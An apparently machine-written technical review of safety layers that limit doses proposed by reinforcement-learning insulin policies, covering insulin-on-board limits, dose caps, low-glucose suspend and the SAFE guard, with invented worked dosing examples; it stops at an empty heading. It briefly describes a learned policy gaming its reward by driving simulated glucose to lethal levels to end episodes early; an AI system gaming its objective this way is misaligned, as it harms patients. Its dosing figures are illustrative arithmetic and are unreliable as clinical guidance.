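# Runtime safety layers around learned insulin dosing policies

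## Insulin dosing, learned policies and the place of a safety layer

Automated insulin delivery treats type 1 diabetes with a glucose sensor, an insulin pump, and a program that decides every few minutes how much insulin the pump should give. In the systems on the market, engineers designed the dosing rule by hand. For more than a decade, researchers have also tried to have a program learn the rule by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out doses, receives a score for the glucose levels that follow, and shifts towards the doses that scored well. The learned rule is called a *policy*. Designers rarely connect a policy to a patient's pump without a *guard*, a runtime safety layer that can shrink, replace or block a dose before the pump delivers it.

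### Insulin, and the two ways of getting it wrong

*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* estimates that about 9.5 million people worldwide had type 1 diabetes in 2025. In this disease, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people with it must take insulin every day for life. *Basal* insulin is a continuous background infusion that covers the hours between meals and overnight. A *bolus* is a larger single dose, taken for a meal or to correct high glucose. The size of a meal bolus depends on a personal ratio of insulin to carbohydrate. Someone who needs one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate takes 6 units for a meal containing 60 grams. A pump delivers both basal and bolus insulin under the skin. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a small sensor under the skin, reports glucose about every five minutes, or about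 288 times a day.

Too much insulin is a more immediate danger than too little. High glucose damages blood vessels, eyes, kidneys and nerves, mostly over years. Low glucose can cause stupor, unconsciousness and death, and Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* that a severe low can kill in under six hours. When glucose falls in a healthy body, the pancreas first reduces its insulin output, and then the body releases glucagon and epinephrine, hormones that raise glucose. In type 1 diabetes these defences are impaired, as Kovatchev (2012) explains in *Diabetes Technology*, and injected insulin keeps working however low glucose goes.

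A safety layer that withholds insulin too readily can cause harm, although most designers treat low glucose as the emergency. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a landmark study of the early 1990s, found that intensive insulin treatment reduced long-term complications but raised the risk of severe low glucose. In the short term, a long enough shortage of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, which can end in coma.

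### Slow insulin and a one-way pump

Delay is one physical reason insulin dosing is hard to guard. Rapid-acting insulin under the skin begins to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. Sensor readings also lag behind blood glucose, because the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells. Kovatchev reports a lag of 4 to 10 minutes in most studies. Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, give upper bounds of 30 minutes for sensing and 20 for absorption, or almost an hour in total. On either account, the controller acts on outdated readings and its corrections take effect late.

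The other fact is that an ordinary pump can add insulin and cannot remove it. Once a dose is under the skin, the patient can eat carbohydrate or wait. (Some research systems carry glucagon as a second hormone.)

Suppose someone takes 6 units of insulin at noon for lunch, then eats only half the meal. At 13:10 the sensor reading drops below 70 mg/dL and a guard stops the pump. The noon dose is now near its peak effect, and stopping the pump can't reverse it. The guard only withholds the next few minutes of basal insulin, most of whose effect would have come later in the afternoon. Many guards therefore estimate *insulin on board*, the insulin already delivered that has yet to act, or try to forecast the low before it happens. The same delay explains *insulin stacking*, in which a controller doses for high glucose, detects no change yet, and doses again, so that doses that may each look reasonable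 add up to an overdose.

### What a policy observes and what it learns

Conventional controllers come in two main types. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller reacts to how far glucose is from target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under different doses and picks the dose with the best forecast. A reinforcement-learning policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps recent data to a dose. It needs neither a target formula nor a model of the patient.

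*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical set-up. The policy receives the last four hours of CGM readings and insulin doses at five-minute steps, 48 numbers of each kind. It gets no information about meals and has to infer them from the glucose curve. Every five minutes it outputs a dose of zero or more. The environment then returns a *reward*, here the negative of a risk score for the current glucose level, and training adjusts the network to maximise the sum of future rewards. A discount factor of 0.99 per step makes later rewards count for less, but a reward four hours ahead still carries about 62% of its weight, so training takes account of a dose's later effects.

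A policy learns to maximize its reward, which may differ from what its designers intended. Fox and colleagues point out that if the reward is always negative, a policy gets the best total by ending the simulation as early as possible, and the simulation ends when glucose reaches a lethal level. To counter this, they added a penalty of 100,000 for any run in which glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. The penalty shapes the doses the policy learns to propose during training, but it does not block any doses once the policy is in use.

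What counts as a dose also varies between systems. The policy of Fox and colleagues chooses an amount of insulin every five minutes, while that of Daskalaki and colleagues adjusts the patient's basal rate and meal ratio once a day. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), basal insulin stays fixed and the policy only recommends boluses and meals. A safety layer that works well on one kind of output may have little effect on another.

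### Virtual patients

If a policy learned insulin dosing by trial and error on patients, some of its errors would put people in hospital. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* describes how a policy in training can prescribe far too much insulin because doing so increases a short-term reward. The amount of experience needed is another obstacle. Fox and colleagues report results on over 2.1 million hours of simulated data, or about 240 years.

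Nearly everyone works in simulation, and most of these algorithms use the same simulator, according to *GUIDE*'s survey of the field. The Universities of Virginia and Padova built the simulator, which combines equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body with models of the sensor and the pump. It has 300 *virtual patients* (100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults), each a set of physiological parameters drawn to match the spread among real people. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery. Even in 2012, it could simulate a day in under two seconds.

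Most learning researchers use Simglucose, an open reimplementation of the 2008 simulator that Xie (2018) describes in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*. It has 30 virtual patients, ten in each age group. The original confines an algorithm to a block inside Matlab Simulink, a commercial modelling package, as *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* explains. The FDA's 2008 decision applied only to the original, although papers sometimes call Simglucose "FDA-approved". Xie offers Simglucose for research only.

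Simglucose follows the 2008 version, which underestimated low glucose, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In 2013 its makers added a stronger effect of insulin at low glucose levels and a model of glucagon. Neither version varied insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal gave the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* credits the 2017 version with adding this variation. A policy trained on the older equations encounters fewer and milder lows than it should, and any guard tested on them has an easier job than it would have in people. Kovatchev, who helped to build the original simulator, warned that good results in it do not guarantee good results in patients, but he considered it useful for ruling out bad designs.

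The set of 30 virtual patients is also small, and many studies train a separate policy for each patient and test it on that same patient. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* uses a stricter split, with 18 patients for training, six for validation and six for the final test.

### Time in range, time below range and the risk index

Studies in this literature often report time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time below range, the share below 70 mg/dL. The consensus targets for most adults, as reproduced in the paper *Time in range*, are more than 70% of the time in range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. Those last two limits are about 58 and 14 minutes per day.

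Both measures only count minutes. A minute at 69 and a minute at 45 weigh the same in time below range, although the second is far more dangerous. The *risk index* deals with depth as well. For a glucose value G in mg/dL, Kovatchev's formula is

risk(G) = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381))²

The inner part stretches the low end of the glucose scale and compresses the high end, so that the two sides become comparable. It equals zero at about 112.5 mg/dL. Squaring it makes every departure count as positive and makes large departures count disproportionately. Three values show the steps:

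| G (mg/dL) | (ln G)^1.084 | after subtracting 5.381 | after multiplying by 1.509 | risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.609 | −0.772 | −1.165 | 13.6 |
| 112.5 | 5.381 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 6.095 | 0.714 | 1.077 | 11.6 |

A glucose reading of 60 mg/dL is about 52 mg/dL below the zero point. A high reading gets the same risk score at about 210 mg/dL, which is nearly twice as far from the zero point. At 40 mg/dL the risk score is already 36.

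A moderate average risk over a whole trace may come from long stretches of mildly high glucose or from a few deep lows. Kovatchev therefore splits the average into a low and a high index, each counting only the readings on its side of 112.5 mg/dL. Papers also use different constants in the risk function. The version that Fox and colleagues took from earlier work gives 25 at 70 mg/dL, where Kovatchev's gives about 8, so their risk figures are not directly comparable with those of papers that use his formula.

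The risk index is often used as the reward as well as the evaluation metric. In Simglucose, the default reward at each step is the decrease in risk since the previous step. A policy trained on that reward and then evaluated by its risk index is scored on the same quantity it was trained to improve, which is one reason to look at time below range separately.

### From sensor reading to delivered dose

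The system of Huang and colleagues includes all the parts, so one of its decisions can serve as the example. The system adds a new CGM reading to the recent history of glucose and insulin. The policy uses that history to compute an infusion rate for the pump, called the *proposed dose*.

A learned forecasting model then predicts glucose under 30 possible dose sequences, each six steps (half an hour) long, and the system discards any sequence in which predicted glucose falls below a floor. (The paper gives the floor as 54 mg/dL in one passage and 70 in another, a large difference for a safety rule.) Of the remaining sequences, the system picks the one with the highest expected reward and sends its first dose to the pump. If none remains, a hand-built safety controller rescales the policy's dose by a factor that depends on the time of day, the glucose level and its trend. The *delivered dose*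 is the dose the pump finally gives.

In an invented example, the sensor reads 118 mg/dL and falling, and the policy proposes 0.4 units. Every forecast that starts with a dose of that size ends with glucose too low, so the safety layer reduces the dose and the pump delivers 0.05 units. Five minutes later, the policy's input history contains the 0.05 units. Because the 0.4 units were never delivered, neither that history nor the trace shows the glucose level they would have caused.

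This check forecasts only half an hour ahead, but insulin takes one to two hours to peak, so a dose can pass the check and still cause harm later. The check also picks the best-scoring safe sequence, which means it can replace a harmless proposal with a better one. Some of the system's time in range may therefore come from this planning step.

Other designs combine learned policies and safeguards differently. In the simulator of Kwon and colleagues, a recommendation also has to pass a model of whether the patient accepts it. This model has its own safety gates, so two layers besides the policy affect the dose the patient receives. In the design of Daskalaki and colleagues, the daily adjustment is half the learned action and half a conservative rule, plus some random exploration. Their simulated patients spent 0.27% of the time in low glucose, an excellent result that can't be attributed to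 the learned policy alone.

*A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* pairs a policy with a built-in safety mechanism. Across its virtual patients, it reports a median of 87.45% of time in range, 0.75% of time low, a risk index of 5.77 and virtually no severe lows. These results could come from a policy that proposes sensible doses and rarely needs the safety mechanism, or from one that regularly proposes dangerous doses that the mechanism catches. Patients do equally well in both cases while the mechanism works. If it fails because of a sensor fault or because a new patient falls outside its assumptions, only the patient with the sensible policy is still protected. A glucose trace records only the effect of delivered doses, so telling the two cases apart requires at least a log of the proposed doses, and preferably a run of the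 same policy with the safety mechanism switched off.

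## How the hand-built guards limit a dose

Most guards around insulin controllers are a few lines of arithmetic. *Coming of age*, a review of closed-loop insulin delivery, lists the common ones: a limit on insulin on board, a maximum rate of delivery, and suspension when glucose is low or falling. These rules use different inputs, so a dose that passes one can fail another.

In an invented example, one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL or covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, and her pump gives 1 unit of basal insulin per hour.

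### Limits on insulin on board

An IOB limit restricts how much insulin may be active in the body at one time. The guard multiplies each past dose by the fraction that has yet to act and adds up the results:

IOB(t) = Σ dᵢ × w(t − tᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the size of a past dose, tᵢ is the time the pump gave it, and w is the *decay curve*, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the insulin acts. The delivered dose is the smaller of the proposed dose and the room left under the limit:

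delivered dose = min(proposed dose, max(0, limit − IOB))

The simplest decay curve is a straight line, w(s) = 1 − s/D, where s is the age of the dose and D is the *duration of insulin action*, the time after which a dose has no effect. Ly, Layne and colleagues (2018), in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump*, describe its use in the Omnipod DASH, a pump made by their employer, Insulet. If the user sets D to 4 hours, a 10-unit bolus from two hours ago counts as 5 units, and the pump subtracts those 5 units from any correction dose it suggests.

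Suppose the invented patient takes 4 units at noon and D is 4 hours. At 13:00 a quarter of the duration has passed, so 3 units are still active. If a policy now proposes 3 more units and the limit is 5, the guard delivers 2. Even without a new dose, the 3 active units could lower her glucose by 150 mg/dL, from 200 to 50, if she eats nothing more.

Real insulin does not fade in a straight line, and many research systems use a two-compartment model instead. Hu and Li (2015), in *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*, set it out. Insulin enters a first compartment at the delivery rate u, moves into a second at a rate set by a constant k, and leaves the second at a rate set by the same constant:

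dC₁/dt = u − k × C₁

dC₂/dt = k × (C₁ − C₂)

IOB = C₁ + C₂

For a single dose, these equations give w(s) = (1 + ks) × e^(−ks). The curve starts flat, falls fastest at s = 1/k, and then tails off. Hu and Li match k to the duration of action, using 0.039 per minute for 2 hours, 0.0195 for 4 hours and 0.0099 for 8 hours. The table applies both curves to the 4 units from noon and shows how much of a 3-unit dose proposed at 13:00 a 5-unit limit allows.

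| Assumed duration | IOB at 13:00, straight line | Delivered | IOB at 13:00, two compartments | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.00 U | 3.00 U | 1.29 U | 3.00 U |
| 3 hours | 2.67 U | 2.33 U | 2.15 U | 2.85 U |
| 4 hours | 3.00 U | 2.00 U | 2.69 U | 2.31 U |
| 6 hours | 3.33 U | 1.67 U | 3.26 U | 1.74 U |
| 8 hours | 3.50 U | 1.50 U | 3.52 U | 1.48 U |

For the same patient, policy and limit, changing one setting from 2 hours to 8 halves the delivered dose. The shape of the curve matters too. With a 4-hour setting, the straight line and the two-compartment curve give estimates that differ by 0.3 units at 13:00 and by 0.7 units at 14:00 (2 units versus 1.3).

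Systems also differ in which insulin they count. The Omnipod figure covers only earlier boluses. In the two-compartment model, u is usually all the insulin the pump gives, so a steady basal rate alone keeps IOB at 2u/k. For the invented patient, with the 6-hour constant of 0.013, that is about 2.6 units. Under a limit of 5 units, she has 5 units of room before breakfast if only boluses count, but about 2.4 if basal insulin counts too. A reader therefore can't reproduce the guard from a paper that reports only "an IOB limit of 5 units."

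### When the assumed duration is wrong

Nobody measures a patient's duration of insulin action from day to day. MiniMed's *Explaining active insulin* gives about 3 to 4 hours for most adults. In *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022) put the usual range at 3 to 5 hours and note that pumps accept settings from 2 to 8 hours. They also cite studies in which absorption varied by 10 to 30% within one person and by 20 to 50% between people. Exercise, heat and changes in insulin sensitivity also affect the duration.

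Setting the duration of insulin action too short is more dangerous than setting it too long, because the guard stops counting insulin that is still active. Suppose the invented patient's insulin acts for 4 hours, but someone has entered 2. At 14:00 the guard counts the noon dose as gone, although 2 units are still active by the straight-line curve. It then allows another 5 units, which brings her active insulin to 7 units despite the limit of 5. The 2 uncounted units could lower her glucose by 100 mg/dL. Walsh, Roberts and Heinemann (2014), in *Confusion Regarding Duration of Insulin Action*, identify wrong duration settings as a potential source of major dose errors. A setting that is too long makes the guard withhold insulin the patient needs, which leaves her glucose too high.

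The error matters because people often take doses close together. DiabetesNet's page *Duration of Insulin Action* cites a study of 396 pump users in which 64% of more than 132,000 boluses came within 4.5 hours of an earlier bolus. Hospitals, where staff give many doses by hand, sometimes use a cruder rule that needs no curve. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* recommends a correction dose of rapid-acting insulin only if more than 3 hours have passed since the last one. In effect, this rule sets w to 1 for three hours, allows no correction during that time, and then sets w to 0.

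Because the duration is uncertain, Villa-Tamayo and colleagues let k vary by 30% either way and calculate the highest and lowest IOB that could result. For the invented patient's 4 units at 13:00, with k centred on the 4-hour value, the range is 2.2 to 3.2 units. Their guard derives its IOB limit from such a range, choosing the boundary based on current glucose, the estimated mismatch between model and patient, and how fast both are changing. It then multiplies the controller's dose by a factor between 0 and 1 to keep IOB under that limit.

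In simulations of virtual adults, time in range was 92.7% with the layer that caps insulin on board (IOB) and 83.8% with the baseline controller. Time low fell from 2.1% to zero, which accounts for only 2.1 of the 8.9 percentage points gained, so most of the gain came from less time with high glucose. The layer multiplies the dose by a factor of at most 1, so it can't add insulin at the step where it acts. The improvement most likely reflects how the controller dosed at other steps, or different tuning behind the layer, and it would be a mistake to credit all of it to the cap.

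Even a perfect IOB estimate doesn't account for glucose or food. With 3 units active and a limit of 5, the simple guard allows up to 2 more units whether the patient is at 300 mg/dL after a large meal, and may need more than that, or at 90 mg/dL with no meal expected. Designers therefore tie the limit to meals or glucose, or pair it with rules that use the sensor reading.

A limit's effect also depends on whether it is inside or outside the controller. Ellingsen, Dassau and colleagues (2009), in *Safety Constraints in an Artificial Pancreatic β Cell*, put an insulin-on-board (IOB) constraint inside a model predictive controller, so the controller accounts for the limit when it searches for a dose. A learned policy does not account for an external limit unless it was trained with the guard in place.

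### Caps on a single dose

The maximum-dose clip delivers the smaller of the proposed dose and a cap. Its only input is the proposed dose, so sensor errors and wrong duration settings cannot change the limit. Ly and colleagues report that Omnipod DASH users can set the maximum bolus anywhere from 0.05 to 30 units, and that the basal rate can be up to 30 units per hour.

A bolus cap has to allow the largest dose a patient could need. The invented patient needs 12 units for a meal with 120 grams of carbohydrate, so her cap can't be lower than 12. But that cap also allows 12 units when she has eaten nothing, which would lower her glucose by a calculated 600 mg/dL and could kill her. The cap therefore catches a misplaced decimal point or a software fault, but does little to stop the ordinary overdoses a badly trained policy would propose.

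The clip also doesn't account for earlier doses. A policy that acts every five minutes under a cap of 1 unit per dose can deliver 12 units in an hour without the clip reducing any of them. A limit on insulin on board (IOB) addresses this problem, which is called insulin stacking.

The pump hardware adds a smaller limit. The Omnipod DASH moves insulin in pulses of 0.05 units, and Ly and colleagues argue that a fault in its drive could release at most one unintended pulse. Because of the pulse size, the pump also can't deliver a proposed dose of 0.07 units exactly. A log that records every difference between proposed and delivered dose as an intervention will include this rounding.

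Hu and Li compute a cap that changes with the situation. They add the insulin needed for the meal to the insulin needed to correct high glucose, and subtract IOB if the sum exceeds it. If the sum does not exceed IOB, their formula sets the cap to the full meal dose, with no subtraction. Suppose the meal needs 3 units and the correction 1. At an IOB of 3.9 units the cap is 0.1 units. At an IOB of 4.1 it jumps to 3. The formula as printed loosens at exactly the point where the patient already has too much insulin, and a programmer who copied it would copy the hole. (Their controller also has a separate IOB limit, which could mask the error in tests.)

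### Low-glucose suspend

Low-glucose suspend sets basal delivery to zero when the current sensor reading is at or below a threshold. It also needs a rule for restarting delivery. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of low blood glucose in children and adolescents, describes a version in which the pump sounds an alarm and, if the user does not respond, stops basal insulin for up to two hours, then resumes at the programmed rate.

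As with the half-eaten lunch, suspension can't reverse a dose already given, but it can offset part of it. Suppose the invented patient has 3 units more insulin on board than her food requires, enough to lower her glucose by 150 mg/dL. When her glucose drops below the threshold, the pump stops her basal insulin, which normally runs at 1 unit per hour, for an hour. Withholding that unit eventually offsets 50 mg/dL of the drop, leaving 100 mg/dL.

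The suspension also takes effect slowly. The withheld insulin would have been delivered evenly over the hour, so its average age at the end would have been 30 minutes. With straight-line decay over 4 hours, only an eighth of it would have acted by then, so withholding it keeps glucose only about 6 mg/dL higher. Over the same hour, 3 units of fresh excess insulin lower glucose by about 37 mg/dL. A two-hour suspension withholds 2 units in total, which still does not cover the excess. After a one-hour suspension, she would have to eat 20 grams of carbohydrate to cover the remaining 2 units of excess.

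*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes societies, likewise advises against suspending basal insulin to treat a low. It adds that most lows in pregnancy occur 1.5 to 4 hours after a meal bolus, because pregnant women need large boluses to limit the glucose peak after eating. Suspending basal insulin does little to offset a large bolus.

Withholding insulin also raises glucose later. After a two-hour suspension, the invented patient is 2 units short, so her glucose will tend to settle 100 mg/dL higher than it otherwise would. If she also ate 15 grams of carbohydrate when the alarm went off, the carbohydrate adds another 75 mg/dL. The position statement calls this combination of suspending insulin and eating carbohydrate double treatment, and advises restarting basal insulin as soon as glucose is back in the normal range.

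### Predictive low-glucose suspend

A predictive guard applies the same kind of threshold to a forecast. The simplest forecast extends the current trend in a straight line:

forecast = current glucose + 30 minutes × rate of change

If glucose is 105 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL per minute, the forecast for 30 minutes ahead is 105 − 30 = 75 mg/dL. That is below a threshold of 80 mg/dL, so the pump stops delivering insulin.

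*Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps to automatically tune the basal*, a review of these algorithms, traces the approach to Bruce Buckingham's group in 2009. Their rule stopped basal insulin for 90 minutes when glucose was forecast to fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. In a second version, the group ran five forecasting methods side by side over 35 minutes, and the pump stopped if two or, in another setting, three of them predicted a low. Requiring more votes reduces false alarms but risks stopping the pump too late.

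Commercial systems differ in when they suspend insulin. According to the pregnancy position statement, Tandem's Basal-IQ suspends it when glucose is forecast to reach 80 mg/dL or less within 30 minutes, or when the current reading is 70 or less. The MiniMed 640G uses a low limit that the user chooses. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, it suspends insulin when current glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above that limit and the 30-minute forecast is within 20 mg/dL of it. With a low limit of 65, the cut-offs are 135 and 85, so a reading of 105 and a forecast of 75 meet both conditions. With a low limit of 50, the forecast cut-off drops to 70 and the pump keeps running, although Basal-IQ would suspend insulin on the same forecast.

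If glucose falls steadily by 1 mg/dL per minute, a predictive rule with a forecast threshold of 80 mg/dL stops the pump at 110 mg/dL, 40 minutes before a plain suspend at 70 would. In those 40 minutes, the predictive rule withholds two-thirds of a unit from the invented patient, which eventually leaves her glucose 33 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise have been. By the time her glucose would have reached 70, however, the difference is only about 3 mg/dL.

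These figures are compatible with the encouraging early trials, in which Buckingham's first algorithm prevented 56% of lows, because the researchers induced those lows by gradually raising the basal rate. Suspension handles that situation best, since the pump stops delivering the insulin that causes the problem. A bolus for a meal that never comes is much harder to handle. *Design of the health monitoring system for the artificial pancreas* (2012) tests a low-glucose prediction module on such a case, with a bolus for 65 grams of carbohydrate. In the invented patient, that bolus would be 6.5 units of excess insulin, and a two-hour suspension would withhold 2 units.

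Straight-line forecasts are also sensitive to noise. If the slope comes from two readings five minutes apart, an error of 5 mg/dL in one reading changes the slope by 1 mg/dL per minute and the forecast by 30 mg/dL. Using more readings steadies the slope but delays the response to a real fall. The trend doesn't reflect insulin delivered too recently to affect glucose. Ten minutes after a mistaken bolus, glucose may still be flat at 105 mg/dL, so the forecast is 105 and the pump keeps running. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* notes that some predictive algorithms therefore use IOB as well as the sensor trend.

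According to the same review, a pump may resume insulin after a fixed interval, when the sensor reading begins to rise, or when a forecast predicts that glucose will rise back above a threshold. The fixed interval is the crudest of these rules because it can restart insulin while glucose is still falling or keep it off long after glucose has recovered.

### SAFE, a guard that moves the target

The rules so far change the dose after a controller has computed it. *Safety auxiliary feedback element for the artificial pancreas in type 1 diabetes* (Revert, Garelli and colleagues, 2013) proposes a guard, called SAFE, that acts one step earlier. When estimated IOB exceeds a limit, SAFE raises the controller's glucose target, and the controller lowers the dose in response.

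Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas*, give the equations. SAFE first computes a switching value:

σ = (IOB − limit) + 10 minutes × (rate of change of IOB − rate of change of limit)

If σ is above zero, SAFE adds 350 mg/dL to the target; otherwise it adds nothing. A filter with a time constant of ten minutes then moves the working target gradually to its new value.

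The second term in σ makes SAFE act before IOB reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is a constant 3.3 units and IOB is 3.1 units but rising by 0.03 units per minute. Then σ = −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so SAFE acts. The same term also releases the controller early. If IOB is 3.4 units and falling by 0.02 units per minute, σ is −0.1 and the target starts to drop back, although IOB is still above the limit.

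The effect on the dose depends on the controller's gain. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues, 2024) uses SAFE with a gain that works out at 0.02 units per hour for each mg/dL above target in someone who needs 45 units a day. The invented patient also needs 45 units a day, and has a steady glucose of 200 mg/dL and a normal target of 100. The table shows the infusion after SAFE switches on, leaving out a separate term in the controller that responds to insulin in the blood.

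| Time since SAFE switched on | Working target | Controller's change to basal | Pump rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100 mg/dL | +2.0 U/h | 3.0 U/h |
| 5 minutes | 238 mg/dL | −0.8 U/h | 0.2 U/h |
| 10 minutes | 321 mg/dL | −2.4 U/h | 0 |

Revert and colleagues tested SAFE on ten virtual adults over ten simulated days, with three meals a day. According to *Closed-Loop Control of Postprandial Glycemia Using an Insulin-on-Board Limitation Through Continuous Action* (Rossetti, Quirós and colleagues, 2017), SAFE cut the time glucose spent below 70 mg/dL by more than half and almost eliminated readings below 50, without adding time above 180.

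Rossetti and colleagues then used SAFE in 20 people, with a system that added the next hour's basal insulin to the meal bolus. SAFE responded to the resulting jump in IOB by temporarily shutting off the pump. This let the designers use a larger bolus, which delivered insulin earlier without adding much to the total. Over the eight hours after a 60-gram meal, time in range was 80% with this system and 64% with ordinary pump therapy. Time below 70 mg/dL was 6.1% and 3.2%, respectively, and the paper gives the p-value for this difference as above 0.05 in one place and below 0.05 in another. No arm of the trial ran the controller without SAFE, so the results can't be attributed to SAFE alone.

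SAFE works by shifting the controller's target. Revert and colleagues state that it can be added to closed-loop controllers of any nature, but a learned policy that maps glucose and insulin history straight to a dose has no target to shift. A designer can get a similar effect by scaling the dose directly, as Hu and Li do. Their guard sets a signal to 1 when insulin on board (IOB) is under the limit and 0 when it is over, averages the signal over ten minutes, and multiplies the controller's dose by the average. If IOB was under the limit for six of the ten minutes, the pump gives 60% of the dose.

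Ahmad and colleagues kept a conventional controller with SAFE for the continuous infusion and used a learned policy to compute only the meal boluses. Their equations add the bolus to the infusion as a separate term, so SAFE does not limit it. The patient receives the full bolus, which raises IOB, and only then does SAFE cut the infusion. If the policy's bolus is 5 units too large, SAFE can withhold 1.5 units over the next 90 minutes in someone with a basal rate of 1 unit per hour.

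### Limits that change through the day

SAFE needs a limit on IOB, and the original papers gave no general method for choosing one. For their trial, Rossetti and colleagues set each patient's limit to the IOB that should remain 90 minutes after the enlarged bolus for the 60-gram test meal. For the invented patient, the two-compartment model with the 6-hour constant puts this limit at about 6 units. When she is asleep with only basal insulin running, her IOB is 2.6 units, so a limit of 6 would let a controller more than double it before SAFE intervened.

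Bertachi and colleagues replaced the single number with two rules. Between meals, the limit follows the patient's usual basal profile:

limit = K × 2 × basal rate / (60 × k)

This is the steady-state IOB from the two-compartment model multiplied by K, and the 60 converts hours to minutes. They set K to 1.3 by day and 1.1 between 23:00 and 06:00. The invented patient's limit is then 3.3 units by day and 2.8 at night, which leaves the controller 0.8 units of room above basal by day and about 0.3 at night. The method assumes the basal profile is correct, so if the programmed basal rate is 30% too high, the limit is also 30% too high. Berián, Bravo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* that results depend heavily on the basal profile in systems that hold it fixed from day to day.

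After a meal, a second rule can raise the limit. The guard waits 1.5 minutes per gram of carbohydrate, or 67.5 minutes for a 45-gram meal. If glucose is then above 150 mg/dL, the bolus was evidently too small, and the guard sets the limit to the current IOB estimate or the baseline, whichever is higher. The limit stays there until glucose drops below 140 mg/dL, so the controller can maintain IOB but not increase it.

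Bertachi and colleagues compared four versions of the system, all with the same underlying controller, in the Virginia and Padova simulator. The simulations covered 14 days, with three meals a day and carbohydrate counts that were wrong by up to 15%. In the table, an event is at least 15 consecutive minutes below 70 mg/dL. Event counts are totals for all the virtual adults, and the other figures are medians.

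| | No limit | Fixed limit | Basal-profile limit only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime mean glucose (mg/dL) | 116.9 | 135.6 | 142.7 | 140.3 |
| Daytime, 70–140 mg/dL | 71.5% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| Daytime, 70–180 mg/dL | 90.9% | 92.7% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| Daytime, below 70 mg/dL | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low events, day | 112 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Low events, night | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

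Any of the three limits cuts daytime lows from 112 to 3 or 4, and the refinements barely matter by day. At night, four lows occur under the fixed limit and none under the basal-profile limit, as the calculation for the sleeping patient would suggest. But the full method also raises mean daytime glucose by about 23 mg/dL and reduces time between 70 and 140 mg/dL by 15 percentage points.

Time in range hardly changes across the four columns, so comparing the guarded and unguarded controllers on that measure alone would make the guard seem to do almost nothing. The figure of 112 also needs some caution, because a controller meant to run without a limit would probably have gentler settings.

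The three remaining lows all came from the meal bolus, most likely because the simulated patient had overestimated the carbohydrate. SAFE could not have prevented them, for the same reason it can't block the learned boluses in Ahmad's system.

### Guards that can raise a dose

At any given step, IOB limits, caps, active suspension, SAFE and scaling factors between 0 and 1 can reduce the controller's dose but can't increase it. This remains true when the IOB limit is raised after a meal, because the higher limit only allows more of the controller's own dose to be delivered. A fault in one of these guards can still harm the patient by withholding insulin for hours, but it can't cause an overdose unless the controller's own dose was already too high.

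In other designs, the guard can raise the dose above what the policy proposed. The planning step in Huang and colleagues' system can replace the policy's proposal with a larger dose that has a better forecast. Daskalaki and colleagues' design averages a learned adjustment with one from a conservative rule, so the result is higher than the learned value whenever the rule's value is higher. A guard also adds insulin if it returns the pump to its programmed basal rate after a two-hour suspension while the policy is proposing zero. Any rule with a default dose for emergencies, such as "if the sensor fails, give basal", does the same.

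Too little insulin is also dangerous, so designers have good reason to want guards that can raise doses. But evidence for a guard that can only lower doses does not apply to one that can raise them. A test of a guard that can raise doses has to include cases where the policy was right to give little or no insulin.

*A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop* describes a system that keeps the SAFE layer and adds a second control loop, which suggests that the patient eat carbohydrate when their glucose is at risk of falling too low. The two loops exchange signals based on the carbohydrate already eaten, because otherwise the insulin loop would try to correct the rise in glucose from the suggested snack.

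### Several rules in sequence

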